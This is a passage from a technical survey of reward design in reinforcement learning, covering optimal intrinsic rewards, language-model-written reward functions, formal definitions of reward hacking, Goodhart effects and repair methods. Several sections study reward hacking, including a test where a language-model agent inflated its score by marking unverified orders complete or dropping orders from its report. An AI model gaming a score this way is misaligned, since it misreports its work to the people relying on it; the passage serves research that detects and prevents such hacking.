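Sorg also tested agents whose models could not represent the world correctly. In one world, the worm was hidden as before. In another, the shortest route to the food ran through a dark room with two squares that the agent could not tell apart. Its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the far side, so it kept going in and coming out where it had started. In the third, a fan blew the agent away from wherever the worm was, but its model assumed that its movements did not depend on the worm's position.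 The table shows meals per 1,000 steps, averaged over runs of 200,000 steps:

| World | Random actions | Fitness-based reward | Best reward found | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 6.0 | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark room | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Fan | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

The reference agent for the hidden worm keeps track of where the worm could be. In the other two worlds, the reference agent is the best of those that stay away from the dark room or the fan. The fitness-based reward did worse than random actions only with the hidden worm, so the most striking result of Singh and colleagues is not typical. But a different reward helped a great deal in all three worlds.

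The best rewards for the dark room and the fan included a penalty for visiting places where the agent's model made poor predictions. This penalty led the agent to take a longer route that its model could predict better. An agent with a perfect model might have gone through the dark room, so the best reward for the limited agent encouraged behaviour that would be a mistake for an agent with a better model.

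Sorg also tested the effect of a short life. A Q-learning agent could eat worms in one corner of a grid, or carry a worm to another corner and use it as bait to catch a fish. The designer valued a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. But the agent took about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, partly because it had to carry the worm all the way without eating it.

Sorg searched for the best reward function for each lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent had time to learn to fish but not to benefit from it. The best reward function therefore rewarded eating worms and heavily penalised eating fish, although the designer preferred fish. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best reward function rewarded eating fish and penalised eating worms, which stopped the agent from eating its bait.

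Sorg compared these agents with ones that used the designer's values, plus whatever constant worked best for each lifetime. With those values, fishing was not worthwhile until the lifetime reached about 40,000 steps. For longer lifetimes, both kinds of agent fished, but the ones with the best reward functions stayed about 450 points ahead because they had started earlier. Unlike the gap from limited planning, this gap had not closed at the longest lifetime Sorg tested.

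### Why people want more than descendants

The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels reached a similar conclusion about human desires in 2006. In a passage that Singh and colleagues quote, they argue that a person who fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants if descendants were all they wanted. Real people lack this understanding, so they leave more descendants if evolution also makes them want intermediate things such as food and sex.

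Sorg discusses their example of snakes, which many people fear even after being told that a particular one is harmless. This general fear makes up for a weakness, even though it looks irrational, because people are not very good at telling snakes apart and a mistake could kill them before they learn from it. The penalty for poorly modelled places made up for the weakness of Sorg's agents in the same way.

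### Why shaping leaves the gap open

Potential-based shaping does not help in the corridor world because it leaves the best policy unchanged. This is also true of the best policy under the agent's faulty model, so the agent returns to the same empty corridor whatever potentials the designer chooses.

In Q-learning, shaping can change what the agent does early in its life. But Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that shaping has exactly the same effect as giving the agent different initial estimates, which learning gradually overwrites. Singh and colleagues point out that in the step condition, any encouragement to open boxes would have to last through 10,000 steps without food.

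Shaping has a similar weakness in policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the policy in the direction estimated to increase reward. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) prove that shaping does not change the average adjustment and can make individual adjustments noisier. They also prove that, with a suitable discount factor and a suitable reward function that is less restricted than shaping, the usual update can match the theoretically correct one. The reward function then makes up for a flaw in the learning algorithm, which is that the usual update leaves out the actor's discount.

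An agent that plans only a few steps ahead is a partial exception. The potential of the last state on a possible path can substitute for the reward beyond the agent's horizon, but it cannot correct mistakes made along the path, such as those from sampling too few possible futures.

Sorg tested this in the board game Othello, with a program that simulated 100 sequences of moves before each turn. One version used shaping, and another used an unrestricted reward, which was based on the same information about the pieces on the 64 squares but could reward every position along the way. When the program looked 16 moves ahead, the version with the unrestricted reward won more games. It had no advantage at 2 moves, and at 32 moves the best results of the two approaches were statistically indistinguishable. Sorg suspects that 100 simulations were too few for such long sequences and left errors that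 neither kind of reward could correct.

### Language models that write reward functions

Singh and colleagues could try thousands of reward functions because each was a short list of numbers. A robot with dozens of joints and sensors needs a more complicated function, so an exhaustive search would be impossible.

*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) used genetic programming, which evolves a population of small programs by repeatedly selecting and altering those with the highest scores. Each program calculated a reward, and the programs were scored by the fitness of agents that learned from those rewards. In a world where the agent had to drink before it could eat, the evolved rewards beat both the fitness-based reward and the best reward found by exhaustive search. Including as many as four irrelevant variables slowed the evolutionary search only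 a little.

In 2023, *Eureka* replaced these random alterations with a language model, GPT-4, which read the simulated environment's source code and wrote reward functions in batches. After each round of training, GPT-4 received the fitness scores and a summary of how each part of the reward had changed, then wrote an improved batch. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), the rewards reached the level of human experts in 83% of 29 environments.

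Later papers define the best reward function with almost the same formula as Singh and colleagues. The main difference is that F usually scores the trained agent instead of its whole lifetime. A search for a reward function can start with the fitness function as its first candidate, as *RPC-Bench* (2026) notes for *Eureka*. If the search also keeps the best candidate it has seen, it will end with a reward that scored at least as well as the fitness function.

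However, the fitness score may not guide the search well. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (Heng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that success is usually rare, so a simple success score contains little information. The paper's system keeps a table of how often each variable has appeared in a reward function and how successful those functions were. The language model uses the table to favour promising variables that it has rarely tried.

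They compared their system with *Eureka* on 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands, giving both systems five rounds of 16 candidates. Their system did better on 9 tasks, equally well on 5 and slightly worse on 6. This advantage is modest, although their system later did better than *Eureka* on two of those 6 tasks when one threshold was set differently.

Other systems change how the candidates evolve. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that rewriting the whole program each time can destroy parts that worked, so it keeps a pool of reusable modules and builds each reward function as a weighted sum of them. *RF-Agent* (2026) treats the process as a tree search, and *R²E* (2026) gives copies of the language model different roles. In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025), the model that proposes rewards is itself a reinforcement-learning agent, rewarded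 for the performance of the policies trained on its proposals.

A second group of systems is designed to work without a human-written fitness function. *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (2025) uses a model that can interpret images to evaluate the trained robot's behavior and suggest changes. Its robots averaged a 93.73% success rate across four manipulation tasks, higher than that of robots trained with rewards from human experts. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) have a language model write three sets of performance measures and select the best candidate by a vote among the sets.

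Cardenoso and Caarls ran their own system and *Eureka* ten times each on each of five tasks, then scored the results with measures they chose themselves. On every task, both systems did worse on average than the simulator's default reward. The best of the ten runs often beat the default, but on the hardest task, making a simulated humanoid run, neither system consistently did. These searches can therefore find better rewards, but a single search often fails to. Cardenoso and Caarls used a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, and half as many candidates per round as Heng and colleagues, which may partly explain why their results for *Eureka* are much weaker than the original ones.

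Comparisons with *Eureka* can therefore mean very different things, because its setup varies between papers. Heng and colleagues gave it 80 candidates per search, and Cardenoso and Caarls gave it 40. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), *Eureka* runs on the much newer GPT-6 Astra but tries only four candidates, to match the training budget of the other methods, so a system that beats it there might not beat a version that tries 80.

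The budgets are small because every candidate normally needs its own training run. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes several ways to reduce this training. In one system, LaRes, all the agents share a store of recorded experience. LaRes recalculates the rewards in that store under each agent's reward function, so every agent can learn from what the others did.

### Would a better learner remove the need?

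If the gap comes from the agent's limits, the designer could improve the agent instead of the reward. Sorg's results support this. With the hidden worm, the old agent ate 74.5 meals per 1,000 steps under the best reward, but an agent that kept track of the worm's possible locations ate 115.3. With enough planning depth, an agent no longer needed a special reward.

More computing power may not be enough, though. Sorg's unbounded agent follows the best possible rule for choosing actions based on past experience, so it already behaves as if it knew what kinds of world to expect. In the step condition, it would look for the boxes during the first half because it would know that food was coming, but an agent with unlimited computing power and no such knowledge would have no reason to look. Samuelson and Swinkels also assume this kind of knowledge when they describe a person who fully understands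 the world.

A longer life helps only in part. Singh and colleagues accept that a simple fitness-based reward would eventually lead to the best policy if the world stayed the same and the agent had enough time and a suitable algorithm. But the meals the agent misses while learning permanently lower its lifetime fitness.

The designer can also improve the reward and the agent together. The 2026 survey describes a system whose candidate programs each set both the reward and what the agent observes. If such a program let the corridor agent observe where it had last eaten, the agent could work out where not to look and might need less reward for novelty.

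### How much of the gain comes from tuning?

A search over reward functions could also succeed by encoding a good policy in the reward. Sorg gives an extreme case, where the reward is 0 for the action a chosen policy would take and −1 for every other action. An agent that looks just one step ahead will follow that policy even if its model of the world is completely wrong, because the search has already worked out which action to take in each situation.

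This cannot explain the results in the box world, because the reward functions there ignored location and the boxes moved from one lifetime to the next. The concern is more serious when a language model can read the source code of a single environment and write any reward function.

A reward function can also be tuned to the details of one agent. In the fishing experiment, the best reward favoured worms for short lifetimes and fish for long ones, and the lifetime at which it switched depended on how often the agent acted at random. An agent that took more random actions was more likely to eat its bait on the way to the fish, so the switch came at a longer lifetime. A reward function that was best for one exploration rate could therefore be a poor choice for another.

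In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) adapts the reward during training to the learner's current policy, so learners that start with different policies receive different rewards for the same task.

Sorg's dark-room experiment had a more encouraging result. When Sorg used the best reward for the dark room in the world with the fan, the agent ate 78.2 meals per 1,000 steps, compared with 80.6 for the reward tuned to that world. The reward tuned to the fan world did as well in the dark room as the dark room's own reward. Rounding the numbers in the reward made almost no difference in either world. This shows that a reward designed around an agent's weakness can work in a new environment, but not that it would suit a different agent, since the agent was the same in both worlds.

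Cardenoso and Caarls measured a narrower kind of tuning, in which a reward function is tuned to one seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. They used one seed throughout each search, then retrained agents on the winning reward function with that seed and four new ones. In the quadcopter and cabinet-opening tasks, some of the reward functions their system found worked much better with the original seed. A designer who needs only one good policy can keep the one from the original run. But results from the new seeds better indicate how well the reward function will work if it is used again, because part of its original score came from a lucky training run.

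## Agents that earn high return and serve the true objective badly

Agent C earned a very high return but ate hardly any meals. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* when an agent collects a lot of reward in a way that serves the designer's true objective badly. More planning depth or a better learning algorithm can free an agent stuck in an empty corridor, but neither would have made Agent C eat more.

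### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a proxy reward, which the agent trains on, with a true reward, which represents what the designer wants and can therefore serve as a measure of fitness. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. The two reward functions are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

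J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In that case, an agent that switches from π to π′ gains proxy reward and loses true reward. The policies of Agents B and C are an example if C's reward function is the proxy and meals are the true objective. Switching from B's policy to C's raises the proxy return from 260 to 410 and cuts meals from 60 to 10.

The definition allows for ties, so a proxy can ignore some distinctions and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom is unhackable, because switching to a set of rooms with a higher proxy return never reduces the number of rooms cleaned. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns 1 and cleaning the other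 two rooms earns 0, even though the owner would prefer two clean rooms.

A small change in what the owner wants can make a safe proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable because it ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

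The cleaning robot has only eight policies, one for each choice of rooms. Most learning agents can take each action with any probability, so they have infinitely many policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that no useful proxy is unhackable for such agents.

Their theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the agent can reach every state, and that rewards depend only on the latest step. It also assumes that the set of policies contains an *open set*, meaning some policy together with every slight change to its action probabilities. A reward function is *trivial* if it gives every policy in the set the same return. Under these assumptions, if two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable on the set, they rank its policies in the same order.

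Suppose that proxy and true return are both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and that one policy is best by both measures and another is worst by both. A third policy has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 0.7. An agent that tosses a weighted coin at the start of its life, and follows the best policy with probability 0.6 and the worst otherwise, has an expected return of 0.6 by both measures. It earns more proxy reward than the third policy but less true reward, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. The same construction works whenever a policy's two rescaled returns differ.

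Most algorithms learn policies that choose actions from the current state alone, so they cannot remember a coin toss. The full proof covers these policies too. It uses the fact that expected return is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state:

J(π) = sum over all s and a of R(s, a) × F(s, a)

R(s, a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy does so, with later visits discounted. (An undiscounted return over a fixed lifetime has the same form, with plain counts.) Each policy is then a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function is a direction in which return rises. The proof has three steps:

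1. Take a policy inside the open set. Slight changes to its action probabilities can move its point a little in any direction that the environment allows.
2. Draw the flat surface through this point on which the proxy return stays constant, and the one on which the true return stays constant. If the surfaces differ, they cross, and there is a wedge between them where the proxy return is higher and the true return is lower. Some policy lies in that wedge, so the pair is hackable.
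3. For an unhackable pair, the two surfaces must therefore be the same. Both returns are linear, so what holds near this point holds for the whole set, and the two reward functions rank every policy alike.

It does not help to consider only policies that are close to optimal, or only policies that take one action almost all the time in each state, because both sets still contain open sets.

Useful proxies can exist when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues claimed that every finite set containing two policies with different visit counts has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding that the visit counts must not all lie on one straight line. The original claim fails for a set of just two policies, whose visit counts always lie on a line. If the true reward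 ranks one policy above the other, any non-trivial proxy either gives the same ranking or reverses it.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that a bad pair of policies exists, but not that training will ever move from the better policy to the worse one, or how much the agent would lose if it did. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

Their definition counts a pair of policies even if the loss is tiny or training would never find the better policy. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, but a policy that solved climate change and left the dishes dirty would make the dishwashing reward hackable.

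Experiments with proxy rewards have had mixed results. Alexander Pan and others, cited by Skalse and colleagues, built proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026), Samanta, Efroni and colleagues trained AI research agents on a proxy score and tested the agents' final results with a separate "gold" evaluation, which could rank results differently. The reward at each step was the improvement in the best proxy score so far, so the undiscounted return was the total improvement. Training on this return improved gold performance in all four research environments, which included symbolic regression and neural network design.

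*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adopts a less strict definition from earlier work, based on the policy that optimisation produces. The definition requires a reference policy, such as an existing system, under which the proxy and true rewards are correlated. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. Training on an imperfect proxy therefore does not count as reward hacking if the resulting policy gets at least as much true reward as the reference policy.

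### Why true performance can rise and then fall

Optimizing a proxy that is correlated with the true objective often improves results on that objective at first and worsens them later. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the pattern with the same geometry of visit counts.

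In a simplified example, an agent lives for 300 steps. Eating a meal takes two steps and opening an empty box takes one. The proxy reward is 1 for each meal eaten or box opened, while fitness counts only meals. At first the agent wastes most of its time and only eats 10 meals and opens 10 boxes.

| Stage of training | Meals | Boxes | Proxy return | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
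| No idle time left | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Best policy for the proxy | 0 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

While the agent has idle time, the fastest way to increase its return is to do more of both activities equally, so fitness rises too. Once it has used every step, it can gain only by replacing one activity with the other. Giving up a meal frees enough time for two boxes, which raises the return by 1 and lowers fitness by 1. The agent therefore keeps gaining return until it eats nothing.

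The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that always take the same action in a given state. Training usually starts inside the solid and moves roughly in the direction that raises proxy return fastest. This also raises true return if the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90 degrees. When training reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, and the new direction may lower true return. The same can happen at each further face.

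A fairly small change in the proxy can change the outcome. In the example, the agent's choice switches at exactly 0.5 per box, where two boxes are worth the same as one meal. If each box earned 0.4, the agent would give up boxes instead and end with 150 meals.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often true return falls in small environments such as grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. For each environment, they drew a random true reward and blended it with a second random reward to make ten proxies, each further from the true reward than the last. They varied the *optimisation pressure*, meaning how strongly a policy favours the actions with the highest estimated value over random ones. In 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, true return was lower at the highest pressure than at some earlier point. This figure includes even tiny drops and depends on how the researchers generated the rewards,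 so we can't infer from it how often proxies written by people will fail.

### Rare outputs and large errors

The same thing can happen when a system chooses among finished outputs instead of moving through states. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt. A language model produces two of them 49% of the time each, and their true values are 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has a true value of 0.4, but a spurious feature gives it the highest proxy reward, 0.64, compared with 0.62 and 0.48 for the others.

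We can see the effect of increasing pressure by multiplying each answer's probability by e^(k × reward) and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. The best policy takes this form when training penalises departures from the original model, and k is larger when the penalty is weaker.

| k | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 300 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

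Moderate pressure mostly replaces the mediocre second answer with the good first one. Strong pressure replaces the good answer with the bad third one, which earns 0.02 more proxy reward. Someone who checked the proxy on ordinary outputs would have found it useful, because the third answer rarely appears among them.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain technical conditions, if a single number controls the optimization pressure, average true reward either always moves in the same direction as the pressure increases or changes direction exactly once. The paper calls that turning point the hacking threshold if true reward starts to fall there. The geometric account allows more turns because the path can change direction at every new face.

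Whether strong selection on a proxy does harm also depends on how common extreme errors in the proxy are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares the distribution of these errors with that of the true goal. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, choosing the highest proxy scores still finds good outcomes. As extreme errors become more common, stronger selection first stops helping and eventually makes the outcome worse.

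### Stopping before the fall

If a designer can limit how wrong the proxy might be, training can stop before true return has any chance of falling. Karwowski and colleagues prove that it is enough to stop when

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in visit counts) < sin θ × (size of the proxy reward)

where θ is the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. The left side is the slope of the agent's own return, so the rule never requires a measurement of the true return.

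In the example with 300 steps, θ is 45 degrees and the right side is 1. The slope is 1.41 while the agent has idle time and 0.45 afterwards, so the rule stops training at 100 meals. But the rule is also very conservative. If each box earns 0.4, it stops training at about 122 meals, although the agent would have reached 150 if training had continued.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of true reward, depending on the type of environment. Losses in the random worlds were uneven, with an average of 10% but a median of only about 0.1%. The guarantee no longer holds if the designer underestimates θ.

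### Repairing the proxy

A designer can instead correct the proxy where it goes wrong. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested this in four simulated environments whose proxies were already known to cause trouble:

| Task | What the proxy gets wrong | What an agent trained on it does |
|---|---|---|
| Set COVID-19 restrictions | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low |
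| Give insulin to a patient with diabetes | Counts the cost of treatment instead of health risk | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
| Control self-driving cars near a motorway | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Blocks the slip road so that motorway traffic stays fast |
| Water tomatoes in a grid world | Gives reward at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | Goes to the sprinkler and stays there |

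Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current version of the reward.
2. Run that policy and a reference policy, which may be quite poor, to produce pairs of histories.
3. Find out which history in each pair a person prefers.
4. Fit a correction to the original proxy so that the returns agree with these preferences.

Many corrections usually fit the same set of preferences, so the method discourages changes to histories that the proxy already ranked correctly. Where the proxy ranked histories wrongly, the method favours lowering the reward for the worse history over raising it for the better one. This suits proxies that reward some bad behaviour too highly, like the one with the sprinkler. When the researchers removed these biases, the resulting policies performed worse and less consistently.

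Each policy's score is its true return, rescaled so that the reference policy gets 0 and a policy trained directly on the true reward gets 1. The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference in all four tasks. New policies trained on the repaired rewards for lockdowns, insulin and traffic came close to the best achievable performance. After two rounds of repair, the method did much better in three tasks than all the alternatives, including learning a reward from preferences alone. In the traffic task, it matched learning from preferences alone.

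However, the researchers simulated the preferences from the true reward, with some noise, instead of collecting them from people. They also used many preferences, with 361 per round for traffic and tomatoes and 6,241 for lockdowns. The method needs a proxy that contains some useful information, and it failed in the tomato world when it started with a random reward function. In the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the patient's results worse again.

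Under stronger assumptions, including noiseless preferences, they also prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, the repaired and true rewards are unhackable with respect to two policies, the trained one and the reference. This is far weaker than being unhackable for all policies, which a theorem by Skalse and colleagues rules out for any repair that does not rank every policy correctly.

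In another experiment, the researchers generated three small worlds with 729 policies each and deliberately built proxies whose best policies would do badly on the true objective. The policies with the highest proxy return ranked at only the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles by true return.

In the tomato world, hacking depended on where training began, even though the reward functions were hackable in both cases. Training on the faulty proxy did not lead to hacking when the agent started from the reference policy, so the researchers had to start it from random settings to produce the hacking they wanted to fix.

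### Equal gaps, different behaviour

An agent can earn a high proxy return but perform poorly on the true objective because it exploited its reward or because it made mistakes that did not lower its reward. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a test that distinguishes these causes in language-model agents.

The agent has to check a list of orders against delivery records, enter the correct quantities with evidence, and submit a report. The study calculates four numbers for each attempt:

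- The *proxy score* is the share of orders in the agent's report that it has marked complete. The agent can see this score.
- *True progress* is the share of required orders with a correct entry, which a hidden program checks.
- The *gap* is the proxy score minus true progress.
- The *counterfactual score* is what the proxy score would have been without a particular trick. To calculate it, the program puts back required orders that the agent removed from its report, or clears completion marks that have no evidence behind them.

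Three scripted attempts at a version with six orders have identical scores and identical gaps:

| What the agent did | Proxy score | True progress | Gap | Counterfactual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked through all six orders but got three wrong | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Did three orders and marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Did three orders and removed the others from the report | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

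The first agent's score stays at 1.0 because there is no trick to undo. The other two lose half their score.

Kezendirane ran 60 attempts with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, as the agent. In 12 of them, the agent raised its score by one of the two tricks. In 29 others, it failed without cheating but still scored above its true progress. Treating every positive gap as reward hacking would have misclassified those 29 attempts, more than twice the number of successful hacks.

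Gaps can also be negative. In a later set of attempts with an even smaller model, 160 of 162 honest failures scored below their true progress, mostly because the agent did correct work but did not mark it complete.

The counterfactual score works only for tricks that the evaluator has thought of. Suppose an agent completes two of four required orders, then adds two irrelevant orders to its report and completes those too. Its score rises from 2/4 to 4/6. A program that checked for the two known tricks missed this one every time. A more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, flagged none of 25 such attempts, even though its explanations usually mentioned the extra orders. Kezendirane also points out that the labels describe behaviour and cannot show whether an agent cheated deliberately or was confused about the task.

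### Reading own return and fitness together

An agent's own return is more informative when we know how much return was achievable under the same reward function. An evaluator can use

relative return = (own return − random policy's return) / (best achievable return − random policy's return)

The best achievable return is usually unknown, so the evaluator has to use the highest return that any known policy has earned. If a better policy exists, the agent's relative return will look too high.

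Agent A earned 40 under its own reward function, where the random policy earned 5 and Agent B's policy earned 60. Its relative return is therefore at most 35/55, or 0.64. Agent C's is 1 as far as we know, because no other policy earned more than 410 under C's reward. Combining relative return with fitness gives four cases:

| | High fitness | Low fitness |
|---|---|---|
| **High relative return** | Reward and learning both work | Check the reward first |
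| **Low relative return** | The reward misses or penalises something useful | Check the learning first |

Agent C belongs in the top right, as do the network defenders that earned a near-perfect return while the attacker controlled most of their machines. Agent A belongs in the bottom right compared with B. A's reward function counts exactly the meals we care about, so the problem is that A did not learn to collect enough reward.

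This reading shows where the problem is, but the best remedy may be to change something else. For example, the agent in the corridor world had low return and low fitness because its model was faulty, but a different reward function helped it greatly.

A faulty reward can also go unnoticed while an agent is too unskilled to earn a high return. The agent with 300 steps begins with a return of 20 out of a possible 300 and a fitness of 10 out of a possible 150, which suggests that the problem is poor learning. More training helps at first but eventually reduces fitness to zero, because the reward was faulty from the start.

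The reading fails in the other direction for the honest failure in Kezendirane's table. All three attempts have the highest possible proxy score but only half the possible progress. The agents did not train on this score, but it can stand in for their own return, so according to the table above, we should check the reward first. This is good advice for the two agents that used tricks. The reward is flawed in the honest agent's case too, since it does not account for wrong quantities, but blocking both tricks would leave that agent's score and mistakes unchanged. A more capable agent might have made fewer mistakes under the same score. Gemini completed the task correctly in 9 out of 10 attempts, compared with 2 out of 10 for the Llama model.

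The agent's own score is still useful here, because comparing it with the counterfactual score shows how much of it came from a trick. To get the counterfactual score, the evaluator changes one part of what the agent did and keeps the scoring rule fixed. An agent's own return is also useful for comparing two learning algorithms trained on the same reward, or for checking whether an agent is still improving.

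Return can provide a warning when the evaluator tracks it alongside fitness during training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats a rise in proxy performance together with a fall in true performance as a sign of over-optimisation. The paper recommends reporting both numbers, because the size of the gap between them depends on the proxy's units. It also notes that an exploit can be present from the beginning, in which case true performance may not fall.

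*Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies models trained for legal reasoning, avoids the problem of units by calculating the correlation between proxy and true rewards over a moving window of recent outputs. A value near 1 suggests the proxy is still working, while a drift towards 0 or below suggests it is failing. But the correlation can fall towards 0 simply because both rewards have levelled off and only random variation remains, so a low value is a reason to check the agent's behaviour before changing its reward.

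## Agents that are fit but do badly by their own reward

Agent C had the highest own return and ate the least. Conversely, an agent can collect more food than its rivals while the rewards it learns from sum to a negative number. Two research teams have built such agents, and both describe the agents' rewards in terms of happiness or well-being.

### Rewards that depend on expectations and aspirations

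People get used to improvements in their lives, and they compare what they have with what they want. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, in *The pursuit of happiness* (2022), asked whether these habits might help a learner even if they make it less happy. They gave Q-learning agents this reward:

w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ)

Here r is the *objective reward*, which is 1 on each step at the food, −1 on a poisoned square and 0 almost everywhere else. Q is the agent's current estimate for the action it has just taken, so the second term compares the reward with the agent's expectation. The third term compares the reward with ρ (rho), an aspiration level set by the designer. The three weights lie between 0 and 1.

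The researchers judged each agent by its total objective reward, so that total is the fitness measure. The agent's own return is the total of the whole expression. The researchers tried 1,330 combinations of weights with a range of aspiration levels and averaged the results over 100 versions of each world.

Most of the worlds were seven-by-seven grids with walls. In one, the food stayed in place for a lifetime of 2,500 steps, and an agent that found it could stay there. In another, the food moved to a different corner every 1,250 steps of a 5,000-step lifetime. In a third, the agent reappeared on a random square whenever it reached the food, and lived for 12,500 steps. The table compares the best agent rewarded only for r with the best agent rewarded only for r − ρ:

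| World | Reward on each step | Total objective reward | Own return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays | 0.3 × r | 1,322 | 397 |
| Food stays | 0.4 × (r − 0.9) | 2,097 | −61 |
| Food moves | 0.4 × r | 840 | 336 |
| Food moves | 0.2 × (r − 0.9) | 2,669 | −366 |
| Random restarts | 0.7 × r | 383 | 268 |
| Random restarts | 0.5 × (r − 0.05) | 772 | 73 |

Each agent's return by its own reward can be calculated from the other figures. In the first world, for example, the agent with an aspiration level of 0.9 had a return of 0.4 × (2,097 − 0.9 × 2,500) = −61. In all three worlds, the agent with an aspiration level had the higher fitness and the lower return by its own reward. Including expectations as well raised fitness to 2,846 in the world where the food moves.

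An aspiration level helps by making the agent explore, much like the small penalty for steps without a meal in the box world. If ρ is 0.95, an empty square gives a reward of −0.95, so visited squares soon look worse to the agent than new ones.

A high ρ also helps when the food moves. If an agent is rewarded only for r, its estimate for the food square climbs towards 100 and takes a long time to fall after the food has gone. With ρ at 0.95, the estimate never rises above about 5, so the agent soon leaves the square and looks elsewhere.

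A badly chosen aspiration level, ρ, can make the agent collect little food. If ρ is −0.1, every empty square gives a reward of 0.1, so the agent can have a positive return without ever finding the food. If ρ is very high, the agent has a large negative return. Dubey and colleagues conclude that the agents with the most objective reward tend to be moderately unhappy, if we treat the reward they learn from as happiness.

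The gap was largest in a task where agents chose repeatedly among ten options whose average payoffs drifted over time. The best agent had an aspiration level that started at 1.5 and rose by 0.005 on each of 5,000 steps. This agent collected 34,609 points, compared with 32,220 for an agent rewarded only for the payoff. But its own return was about −35,000, because its aspiration levels were subtracted from its payoffs and added up to about 70,000. Its rewards also fell over time.

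### Adding a pain signal

In *Exploration Through Introspection*, Petrowski and Gašić (2026) subtracted a fourth term, w₄ × P, from the same reward. P is the agent's estimate of the probability that it is in a hidden state called "pain". The program labels each step "noxious" if the first three terms sum to less than zero and "harmless" otherwise, and then updates P.

They compared two ways of updating P. In the "normal pain" model, a noxious label is eight times as likely in the pain state as outside it. P settles at about 0.05 during a run of harmless steps and about 0.75 during a run of noxious ones. In the "chronic pain" model, a noxious label has a probability of 0.6 in either state, so the labels give no information about the state and P stays at about 0.78 regardless of them.

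The researchers tried 312,130 reward functions in each of two grid worlds and ran 300 lifetimes with each. They grouped the reward functions by the terms they used and picked the one in each group whose agents collected the most food reward.

In the world where the food moves, the best chronic-pain agent in the group with objective reward and expectations collected 4,214.6 units of food reward, compared with 3,814.0 for the best normal-pain agent and 2,371.0 for the best agent without a pain term. The chronic-pain agent's summed well-being, which is its own return, was negative, while the normal-pain agent's was positive.

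The chronic-pain agent's weight on pain was 0.5, so it lost about 0.39 on every step, or 1,944 over its lifetime. The food did not make up for this loss. It was worth 0.4 × 4,214.6 = 1,686 before a small adjustment for expectations.

This steady deduction works like an aspiration level. It lowers the estimates for squares the agent has already visited and keeps the estimate for the food square low. With the chosen settings, that estimate settles at about 0.04 for the chronic-pain agent and 1.6 for the normal-pain agent, so the chronic-pain agent moves on sooner when the food disappears. Petrowski and Gašić compare its behaviour to seeking relief, because its well-being rises to about zero at the food and drops again as soon as the food is gone.

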